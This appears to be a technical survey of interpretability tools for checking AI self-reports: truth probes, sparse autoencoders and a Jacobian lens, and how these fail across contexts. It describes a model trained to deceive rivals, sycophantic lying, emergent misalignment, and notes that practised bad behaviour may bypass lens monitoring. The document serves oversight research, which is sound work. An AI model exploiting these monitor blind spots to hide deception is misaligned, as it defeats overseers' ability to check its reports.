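To train a probe for truth, the evaluator records the activation $h$ at the same layer and position for many true and false claims, then fits a weight for each number in $h$. This is usually done by logistic regression, which Plunkett and colleagues used to fit weights for the attributes of a condo. The method assumes that truth lies along a single direction, which the weights define, and that nothing else separates the two sets of claims. Fitting is quick, but every new concept needs its own labelled examples. As a first control, the evaluator can shuffle the labels and retrain the probe, which should then do no better than chance on new cases. A harder control tests the probe on true claims that sound unlikely and familiar claims that are false. A probe that had learned plausibility would pass the first control but fail the second. Even a probe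 that passes both may detect information that the model encodes but doesn't use, as Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

An evaluator can get a concept direction without any fitting by subtracting the mean activation for false claims from the mean for true ones. Any other property that differs on average between the two sets also affects the direction. Suppose the true claims came from encyclopedias and the false ones from gossip sites, and two numbers in the activation track truth and formality. If the averages are (1, 0.8) for true claims and (-1, -0.8) for false ones, the direction is (2, 1.6). A false claim in very formal prose, at (-1, 2), then has a dot product of $-2 + 3.2 = 1.2$ with the direction, which puts it on the "true" side.

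The remedy is to vary everything except the concept. When Gurnee and colleagues wanted a direction for an unspoken idea such as China, they averaged over prompts that hinted at China through different clues and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average over all the ideas they were studying. An evaluator who goes on to steer with such a direction also needs a push of the same size along another concept's direction, because any large enough push may disturb the answer. (Whether the direction keeps its meaning in a new kind of conversation needs a separate test.)

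Both methods find only what the evaluator thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $z$ holds the strength of each feature, $\sigma$ sets most of the strengths to zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. A typical dictionary for GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, has 16,384 features, of which 64 are active on any token. The evaluator reads text that activates the features and hopes to find a feature for true claims, or even one for checking claims.

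This method assumes that activations are sums of a few recurring directions and that the concept has its own direction. It is expensive because someone has to train a dictionary for each layer of interest and then interpret its features. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the AI platform Hugging Face, notes that the developers of one public collection of SAEs named cost as a barrier for anyone outside a large lab. The control is to retrain the dictionary from a different random start and see whether the feature reappears.

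### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic released the Jacobian lens, an instrument designed with reports in mind. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) outlines how it works. For every word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to say that word at some point in the future.

To build it, imagine nudging the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ by a tiny amount. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer activation $y_{t'}$, where $t'$ is the same position or any later one. For a small enough nudge, the shift is the nudge multiplied by a matrix, the Jacobian, which gives the rate at which each number in the final activation changes with each number in the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues computed Jacobians on 1,000 prompts resembling the text that models are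 first trained on, and averaged them:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{all prompts, all } t' \ge t}{\text{average}} \; \frac{\partial y_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by this average and then treat the result as if it had come from the end of the model:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The function norm is the model's usual rescaling. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ is the model's own last step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens at the top of the list are the reading. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction for one token, so the lens also supplies a concept direction for every word that is a single token. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in most of the experiments, the researchers stopped one layer short of the end, because the last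 layer sometimes added noise.)

A Jacobian from one prompt would mix what an activation generally disposes the model to say with its effects specific to that prompt. Suppose a nudge along some direction raises the score of "France" by 0.2 in each of 100 contexts, and raises the score of "Paris" by 5, but only in the two contexts that ask for a capital. "Paris" rises more in those two contexts, but its average increase across all 100 is 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 for "France". Averaging therefore keeps the concept's name but loses its use in answering questions about capitals. Including later positions similarly reduces the influence of timing, because a word counts even if the model would say it only much later in the text.

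This makes the lens poor at predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues compared it with two older methods: the logit lens, which leaves out $J_\ell$, and the tuned lens, which learns a map from each layer to the model's eventual output. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at next-token prediction through most of the network. But on six sets of prompts where the model had to work out a known intermediate idea, it ranked that idea highest. The tuned lens tended to show the final answer instead. The logit lens did nearly as well as the Jacobian lens on some sets and needs no fitting, so it is a sensible first try in the later layers.

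*J-Space* compared the two lenses on Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens gave "been", "not" and "a" at the earlier displayed layers, and "spider" appeared only after layer 26 of 34. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" replaced it.

Fitting the lens requires no labels, and Gurnee and colleagues found that even 10 prompts were enough to beat the other two lenses. Each reading then takes one matrix multiplication per layer. The lens loses accuracy on individual prompts because it approximates nonlinear layers with an average linear map. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the bias this introduces and interprets a reading as an expectation over the model's future outputs. *A Mathematical Theory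 of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours "coherent" features, roughly those whose effects grow and stay aligned as they spread through the network. A concept could therefore be present but rank low if the model uses it in some other way.

| Instrument | What it assumes | What it costs | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The concept lies along one direction and the labels track nothing else | Labelled examples for every concept | Shuffled labels, and cases where the concept parts from its usual companions |
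| Difference of averages | The two sets of prompts differ on average only in the concept | Two matched sets of prompts | Varied wording, and an equal push along another concept's direction |
| SAE feature | Activations are sums of a few recurring directions, one of them for the concept | Training a dictionary for each layer and interpreting it | A second dictionary from another random start |
| Jacobian lens | The concept has a one-token name and an average linear map is good enough | One fit per model on unlabelled text | Swapping the concept for another and watching the output |

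### Which concepts a model can report

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was high in the lens, and the model answered "Soccer". To find out whether the answer came from there, they exchanged the activation's amounts of the two concepts, soccer and rugby. With the two lens directions as the columns of a matrix $V$, and $V^{+}$ its pseudoinverse (which reads off how much of each direction the activation contains),

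$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\text{swap}(c) - c\big)$$

If the activation measures 3 along the soccer direction and 0.5 along the rugby direction, the swap changes these values to 0.5 and 3 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. After the swap, the model said it had been thinking of rugby.

Some effect like this was to be expected, since the researchers built the lens from effects on output. It is more informative to test whether other representations of the same concept would work as well, so they built concept vectors without the lens, using much the same "Tell me about" recipe as Zou and colleagues. They then split each vector into two parts: the closest match they could make by adding positive amounts of 16 lens directions, and the remainder. They call the set of all points that a few lens directions can make in this way the J-space. It isn't a separate region of the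 model or a subspace in the mathematical sense, because with no limit on the number of directions they could build almost any activation.

The J-space part held a median of only 6 to 7% of a concept vector's variance. The researchers repeated the swap with each part and counted how often the new concept reached the model's top five outputs:

| What they swapped | Target reached the top five |
|---|---|
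| Pure lens directions | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

They also ran the remainder swap while holding the relevant lens coordinates at their original values in every layer, which kept the concept from re-entering the J-space. The effect fell to zero, so the remainder's small influence on the report seems to have passed through the J-space too.

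The researchers scaled all the swaps to the same size. A part with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so equal scaling magnifies it nearly four times as much as the remainder. The experiment therefore shows which directions can change a report, but doesn't show as well how much each contributes at its natural strength. Reaching the top five is also a weaker result than changing the model's answer. Still, the gap between 59% and 5% is large. It matters to anyone using a difference of averages, because over 90% of such a direction may have almost nothing to do with what the model can report.

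A second experiment, using concept injection, showed the same pattern. When the researchers injected the lens direction for "lightning" while the model read a question about planted thoughts, the model reported lightning, and the word did not appear earlier in its reply. Injecting only the J-space part of a concept vector worked nearly as often as injecting the pure lens direction. Injecting the rest of the vector rarely worked, even at several times the strength. Reports of planted concepts also depended on a small set of attention heads that carry J-space content from one position to another. Switching off the 1% of heads that do this most strongly cut the reporting rate from 0.54 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce it.

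The same directions matter for reasoning that the model never puts into words. In 90 prompts that required an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the J-space part of that step's representation changed the answer to match the new step in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, but only 6% when the J-space was held fixed. The remainder had a larger effect here than it did on reports, which is a reason not to treat the J-space as the only place where reasoning happens.

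Anthropic commissioned Nanda, the head of language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, to write *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). He accepts the paper's central claim that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory that the lens can read. He expects the lens to be useful but limited in practice, mainly for suggesting hypotheses during audits. He also replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, according to the volume of commentaries that includes his review and those of Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues.

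### When the question puts the concept there

A model can use a property without the property's name appearing in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 either to predict the next word of a short passage or to name some property of the text, such as its tense or the part of speech that should come next. The passage was the same and came after the question in both cases, so any difference in the lens had to come from the question.

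In one example, the next word had to be an adjective. When the model was asked to continue the passage, it supplied "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens. When it was asked which part of speech came next, it answered correctly, and words for "adjective" appeared at three positions. In another passage, "past" appeared only when the model was asked when the events took place. The researchers found the same pattern for dialect, register, grammatical number and tone. When the model only had to continue the text, its continuation always respected the property, though the property's name appeared at few positions or none.

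An experiment on line lengths tests this result causally. In eleven passages with lines of a fixed width, the model broke its own lines at about the right column while essentially no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked for the width of one passage, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at 20 positions. The researchers then swapped every count in the forties for one in the sixties. The stated width changed to "65", but the line breaks did not move when the model was only continuing the text.

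The lens can also show a word that the model isn't using. On Spanish passages, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about as often when the model was continuing the text as when it was naming the language. Swapping it for "French" changed the language the model named on essentially every trial, but the model still continued the text in fluent Spanish.

This complicates any report made on request. When a model judges a news story, the truth of the claim may influence its verdict automatically, much as the model breaks lines, with nothing like "true" or "check" in reportable form. Asking how it reached the verdict can bring the concept into the lens, and the model then reports it. If it says "I checked whether the claim was true", it would be right that truth affected the verdict but could be wrong about the check, which may have happened only when the question was asked. Finding "true" in the lens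 during the report cannot show whether the model checked before giving its verdict, because "true" would be there either way.

In a standard language model, later text cannot change the activations at earlier positions. An evaluator can therefore let the model give its verdict, save those activations, and only then ask for the explanation. If the lens finds the concept in the saved activations, the request for an explanation did not put it there. If the concept appears only afterwards, the report may still be correct, but the lens result does not support it, and the evaluator needs another tool, such as a probe, to check whether the information was present earlier in some other form.

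Prompt wording also needs a control. In a related experiment, mentioning a concept made it appear in the lens on most trials, almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it did. So a prompt that contains the word "true" could by itself produce a reading of "true". One control is to keep the word in the prompt but change the task to one where truth is irrelevant.

Using the lens and a probe together can distinguish what the model has been told to think about from what it has detected. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. "Python" typically rose by several standard deviations in the lens, but a probe for the actual programming language, with its J-space part removed, hardly moved. The probe did move when the code was really Python. Tense showed the opposite pattern. A sentence in the past tense raised the tense probe by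 six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's list. Similarly, "checking" might appear in the lens because a model was told to be a careful fact-checker, whether or not it checks the claim.

### What the lens leaves out

The lens has directions only for single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black", and "prompt injection" appears as two words that the reader has to combine. Gurnee and colleagues tried an extension that covers about 12,700 common words by averaging activations from just before each word would come up. It can show "blackmail" as a whole word, but it sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

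A reading is also an unordered list, so someone who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" has to guess how they relate. This is harder when the report is about an activity. "Claim", "true" and "check" would fit a model that checked the claim, one that noticed it should check it, and one that was reading about someone else checking it. Some readings make no sense, and the researchers don't know whether those are noise or content they failed to recognise.

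Empty readings are also ambiguous. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens yields almost nothing, perhaps because nothing reportable has formed there yet or because the average map doesn't work that far from the output. The researchers also tested whether one swap would carry over to different questions about the same thing. It changed the answer as intended in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with number words. This result is ambiguous too, because the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its directions for them may not match the lens's. Failures were concentrated where the original concept was weak in the lens, so an evaluator whose swap fails should check how strongly that concept was present.

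Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space would catch everything of concern. Well-practised behaviour, such as line-breaking, can bypass it, and they see no reason why well-practised bad behaviour could not do the same.

### Features that change with the training run

SAEs can represent concepts that have no one-word name, so they could fill some of these gaps. But which features an SAE learns depends partly on chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found in 2025 that two SAEs trained on the same activations of Llama 3 8B, differing only in their random starting weights, shared about 30% of their features. If a feature labelled "claim is false" appears in only one of the SAEs, the evaluator has reason to wonder what the label refers to.

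Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this feature by feature. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted two features as the same if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). For each feature in one run, they estimated the chance of its returning in another:

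$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{other runs with a matching feature}}{95}$$

A feature counts as stable here if it returns in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it returns in at most 5%. Stability depends on how the SAE limits the number of active features. TopK keeps the $k$ strongest, a penalty discourages all features from activating, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and the hierarchical version of TopK trains for several values of $k$ at once.

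| Method | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The methods that rebuild activations best have fewer stable features. More training helps only up to a point, and about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

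The unstable features matter less than their number suggests. Because they fire less often, the researchers removed four of them for every stable one, but this still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable features did. The unstable features are also more superficial. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features. A concept like truth is therefore more likely than a spelling pattern to be a stable feature, though the evidence comes from a very small model.

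A feature can have a convincing description without being stable. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. The features could still score highly on how well their descriptions predicted when they fired, but hardly any reappeared across runs. An evaluator who read only the descriptions could have wrongly concluded that the model had learned concepts.

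Individual unstable features seldom return, but together they cover a similar region of activation space in every run. This can happen because two dictionaries can divide the same region differently. For example, a direction at an equal angle to three perpendicular directions has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ with each of them, so it fails the 0.7 test, yet the sum of the three points in exactly the same direction. Gerasimov and colleagues produced the effect on purpose in artificial data, which shows that it can happen but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

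They also pooled features from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear and briefly trained a new dictionary from them. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. This method requires training several SAEs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, instead predicted stability from six statistics of a single run. On Pythia-70m, another very small model, a classifier using all six ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature lies to its ten nearest neighbours. To the researchers' surprise, features in crowded regions were more stable. They checked whether these features were just matching any nearby direction, and found that matched features mostly fired on the same tokens (median correlation 0.90).

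Their classifier transferred well to larger Pythia models, but on GPT-2 it scored 0.414, worse than guessing. One of the six statistics varied 142 times as much on GPT-2 and outweighed the other five. After the researchers rescaled the statistics using GPT-2's own values, which requires no new labels, the score rose to 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a classifier trained directly on GPT-2.

Both teams kept the training data and its order the same across runs. Lim and colleagues say this probably makes features easier to match, so dictionaries that different labs train separately may agree less. If an evaluator's "claim is false" feature does not appear in a second dictionary, the region it belongs to may still be worth testing. The evaluator could remove the whole region from the activations and see whether the verdict changes. This would give evidence about that group of features, but not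 about the label on any one of them.

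## Testing whether a concept keeps its meaning when the context changes

An evaluator who has found a stable feature or an accurate probe knows how it behaves on the prompts used to find it, but the self-report being checked usually comes from a different context, often late in a long conversation. Truth is the best-studied concept, because researchers have built many probes for it and critics have spent several years finding cases where those probes fail.

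*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the dispute. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann replied that such classifiers fail in elementary ways, such as on negated statements. A classifier that had learned which word pairs are familiar might do well on "Paris is in France" and badly on "Paris is not in Spain". Even if it were very accurate on familiar statements, its output would be weak evidence of what the model believes.

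Some of these failures can be fixed. Bürger and colleagues, cited in Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), found that a direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes truth with sensitivity to negation. Adding negated statements to the training set separates the two. It is hard to predict which changes will matter. On medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that a change of register left the truth direction largely intact. Switching to a different collection of exam questions did more damage than switching medical specialty.

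### A direction that reverses during a conversation

In those tests, the evaluator swaps one dataset for another. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for changes within a single conversation. Their main model was Google's Gemma 3 27B. They prepared yes/no questions in which "yes" was correct as often as "no", so a probe could not succeed by detecting the word "yes". Some were generic, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are subjective conscious experiences.)

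For each question the researchers inserted "Yes" as the model's reply, then "No", and recorded the activation at that word each time. This shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it would not have given. They fitted a logistic regression to the generic questions with nothing else in the context, holding out 10% of them. Write $\phi(q, a)$ for the probe's score when answer $a$ follows question $q$, with $a^+$ for the factual answer and $a^-$ for the other. The margin score is

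$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

If the factual answer scores 3 and the false answer scores -2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes those scores to -1 and 2, the question subtracts 3. A negative total means the probe now scores false answers higher than factual ones on average. A shift that moves both scores equally doesn't change the margin, but it can cause errors in a probe with a fixed threshold.

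In the first test, the user starts a game of opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow, including the reply that the Earth is larger than the sun. The probe's margin on held-out science questions shrank after the instruction and turned negative over the next turns. A direction for ethics also reversed. The probe had apparently learned something like "the answer expected here", which in ordinary chat is also the true answer.

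The researchers therefore refitted the direction, adding opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set. The new direction had to rank the factual answer higher with or without the game. They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One, from earlier research, was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model explained the spiritual power of chakras and ended by describing itself as a god.

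On generic questions the margin stayed roughly the same. On questions about the conversation's own topic it became negative in both cases. Gemma's accuracy in answering the questions shows a similar split:

| Questions | Empty context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
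| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

A probe tested on a few well-known facts in the middle of a conversation would therefore pass, even while ranking the answers on the topic under discussion backwards.

The researchers tried several variations to narrow down the cause. Gemma had not written either conversation, but the direction also reversed when they repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and one denying it, the margin shifted back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a language model that becomes conscious. The large changes came when the model had spoken as someone who held the view; false content in the context is not enough to cause them.

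They were also partly reversible. When the researchers added one exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the user reveals that it was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies, the margin moved a long way back, though not to a clearly positive value. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed the same reversals more weakly and the 4-billion-parameter model hardly at all, so the problem may be worse in larger models. Outside the Gemma family, the team reproduced only the opposite-day result, on Qwen3 14B. That model answered the consciousness questions at about chance from the start, so there was no baseline for comparison.

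The effect of steering can also change with context. The researchers used a direction from just before the answer that predicts whether the model will say "yes". Adding this direction in an empty context pushed the model towards "yes" on the chakra questions, but adding it after the chakras conversation pushed the model towards "no". The effect did not reverse on the consciousness questions, so a steering result that holds in one long conversation may not hold in another.

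The team tested only a few conversations and chose dramatic ones. They also read the factuality direction after the answer was in place, so the experiment doesn't show that this direction helps produce answers.

### How much of a direction two contexts share

A reversal is the extreme case, and often a direction will only have turned part of the way. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, use a simple measure of this. Let $u_A$ be the average activation for true claims minus the average for false ones in context A, and $u_B$ the same difference in context B. The measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

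$$\alpha = \frac{u_A \cdot u_B}{\lVert u_A\rVert\,\lVert u_B\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that both contexts use the same direction, 0 that the directions are at right angles, and -1 that they are opposite. Yang and colleagues derive how well a probe along $u_A$ will do in context B. If the probe's scores there follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_B$ within each class, then

$$\text{accuracy in B} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert u_B\rVert}{2\sigma_B}\,\alpha\right)$$

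where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take an invented case in which the class means lie 2 apart in both contexts and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. At home $\alpha$ is 1, and the probe is right $\Phi(1)$ = 84% of the time. In a context where $\alpha$ is 0.6, accuracy falls to $\Phi(0.6)$ = 73%. Where $\alpha$ is -0.6 it is 27%, so the evaluator would do better to reverse every verdict, but would need labelled cases to know that.

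The formula assumes the evaluator has recentred the threshold by moving it to the midpoint between the two class means in the new context. Without that step, accuracy can be much lower. If $\alpha$ is 0.6 and the new context also raises every score by 2, true claims average 2.6 and false ones 1.4. With the old threshold at 0, the probe classifies nearly everything as true and is right 54% of the time. Recentring needs labels from the new context, or at least a sample known to be half true and half false.

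A lower cosine does not always mean lower accuracy. If the class means in context B were 4 apart instead of 2, a cosine of 0.6 would give 88% accuracy, which is higher than in the original context.

The plain cosine has another weakness in large models, because it counts every dimension equally and activations hardly vary along most of them. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The plain cosine between two probes' weights accounted for 56% of the variation in how well they transferred. A version weighted by $\Sigma$, the covariance of the test activations, accounted for 98%:

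$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

For example, two probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, -1) have a plain cosine of 0. But if the first number in the activation has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, then the weighted cosine is (100 - 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98. The probes would rank almost all cases alike.

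An evaluator also needs to know how large a cosine could arise by chance. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) compared the cosines they measured with cosines for randomly paired images. They studied 46 image models and asked whether the step from "two" to "three" has the same direction for handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres. Within one kind of image, the direction was always more consistent than chance. Between kinds, it was more consistent than chance in only 46.9% of comparisons, and some of the cosines that beat chance were as low as 0.03. In the invented case above, a cosine of 0.03 would give 51% accuracy, so beating chance is weak evidence that a probe is usable.

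The result also depends on which layer is tested. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured the angle between truth vectors with and without supporting text in four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. The vectors were almost at right angles in early layers and closest in direction in the middle ones. The angle was larger when the added text contradicted what the model had learned in training. However, each vector comes from comparing an instruction to support a statement with an instruction to refute it, so it may partly reflect the instruction rather than truth.

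### Three explanations for a reversal

A truth probe could reverse, as it did in the chakras conversation, for at least three reasons. The model's concept of truth may have changed, so that it now classifies different claims as true. The model may be playing a character and representing what is true for that character. Or the probe may never have measured truth.

Jayabahu built a game to show how easily the last of these can happen. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only to those trials could be measuring either one, and more ally data would not settle which. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the two labels are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must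 add up to 1.

He tested this on a Gemma-2-9B model that reward training had taught to deceive rivals every time. At the final layer, the probe fitted to ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, while a probe fitted to both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. An evaluator with only the first probe could easily have concluded that the model had stopped representing the truth or was hiding it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole gain. The prompt also states the bit, so the second probe may be detecting a copy retained from the prompt rather than anything the model worked out.

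Fitting a new probe in each context can exaggerate how much a concept changes. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of the instruction to deceive. Probes refitted for each variant had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000, so most of the apparent change came from the refitting. On one variant, both probes were perfect on ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986.

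Freezing a probe also has a risk, because the information can remain readable in a new setting while its relation to the activations changes. When the model had to infer the bit from a comparison of two quantities, a probe frozen from the original game fell to 0.282, while a refitted one reached 1.000. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) describes a similar pattern for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct.

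To tell whether a model is only playing a role or its concept has changed, the evaluator can test how committed the model is to the claim. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters such as Darwin. They scored statements that are false today but that the character would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light. They also had the model assert such a claim, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another test, they asked the model a question whose answer depends on the claim.

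Prompting the model to play a character barely changed the probe's scores, which are scaled so that the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1. The table compares three kinds of training. Open Character Training is an intensive method that teaches a character's worldview. Emergent misalignment is the broad misbehaviour that can follow from narrow harmful training, here on bad medical advice.

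| Training | Movement towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 in-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different false claims, and its probe figure covers only claims about historical evil, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, the model in the first row seems to have been acting. It often withdrew a claim while staying in character, so it wasn't simply dropping the role under pressure. In the second row, the model defended its claims as firmly as the misaligned model did, but its probe reading moved less than half as much, so an evaluator needs both kinds of evidence. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probe may track plausibility or coherence rather than belief.

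Sturgeon and colleagues found that role-play hardly moves the truth direction, which seems to conflict with the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues saw. Sturgeon and colleagues scored freestanding statements under a character prompt, while Lampinen and colleagues scored answers to questions after a whole conversation in the role. The position of the statement probably doesn't explain the difference, since Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved it into the model's own turn. The two directions may measure different things.

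One experiment could separate the three explanations. After the chakras conversation, the evaluator asks the questions again, first in the role and then after a message that ends it. The evaluator also challenges the claims and asks about their consequences. Finally, the evaluator fits a second probe to other role-play conversations, using questions on their own topics with labels for what is actually true, and applies it to this one. The explanations predict different results:

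| Explanation | Original probe after the role ends | Challenges and consequences | Second probe during the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept changed | Stays reversed | The model defends the claims and reasons from them | Reversed |
| The model adopted a role | Recovers | The model withdraws the claims outside the role | Reversed |
| The probe never measured truth | Could do either | Unrelated to the probe | Correct |

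The existing evidence favours role-playing as the explanation. The margin changed with the speaker in the scripted argument, partly recovered after the self-criticism and hardly moved after stories. But the only role-like context in the training set was opposite day, so a probe trained on a wider range of roles might have stayed correct throughout.

### Fitting one direction across several contexts

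A wider training set may help. Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe transferred well to the other kinds, but the probes failed on sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user (AUROC about 0.55). A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so a general direction existed, but training on a single dataset did not find it.

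Chat training seems to make sycophantic lying harder to detect with probes for the other kinds of truth. Those probes detected it with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version. An ordinary truth probe may be least useful in cases like the medical model that leans towards its user's diagnosis.

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, offer a method for using several contexts, which they call environments. A pooled probe can fail because it learns a feature that goes along with the concept only in some environments. It can also fail because the model really does encode the concept differently in each. Their method, Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE), fits one shared direction $w_0$ and, for each environment $z$, a residual $w_z^\perp$ at right angles to it. With both directions scaled to length one, the score for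 an activation $h$ is

$$c = \hat w_0^\top h + \hat w_z^{\perp\top} h + b$$

If the concept lies along (1, 1) in one environment and (1, -1) in another, the shared direction is (1, 0) and the residuals are (0, 1) and (0, -1). CARE learns all the directions together. One part of its training objective rewards accurate combined scores, and another keeps each residual informative on its own. An optional penalty discourages the shared direction from working much better in some environments than in others. In a new environment, the evaluator can use the shared direction alone.

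The main test builds a false clue into the training data. For the concept of singular versus plural subjects, 95% of singular subjects appear in simple phrases and 95% of plural ones appear in phrases with a relative clause. A probe that detects only the relative clause is about 95% accurate in training, 50% accurate when relative clauses are equally common with both kinds of subject, and 5% accurate when the training pattern is reversed. For harmful requests, the false clue is whether the request is direct or disguised, for example as role-play. The table gives accuracy at layer 10, first with the training pattern and then with it reversed.

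| Concept and model | Difference of averages | Logistic regression | CARE, shared direction | CARE with residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular or plural, GPT-2 | 93.3 → 6.0 | 93.2 → 19.2 | 99.4 → 84.5 | 99.7 → 85.9 |
| Singular or plural, Ministral-3B | 93.3 → 6.0 | 92.9 → 7.2 | 99.0 → 79.4 | 93.3 → 6.1 |
| Harmful request, Gemma-2B | 94.7 → 44.0 | 94.5 → 46.5 | 91.0 → 81.5 | 96.7 → 43.4 |
| Harmful request, Qwen2.5-7B | 95.3 → 24.0 | 94.6 → 33.6 | 95.9 → 44.5 | 95.8 → 42.0 |

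The difference of averages scores almost the same on grammatical number as a detector of relative clauses would. CARE's shared direction does far better in the first three rows. With Qwen, the shared direction still scores below chance when the link is reversed, so the method reduces the problem but does not remove it. The residual can bring the false clue back, as it does with Ministral, and training accuracy does not show when this happens.

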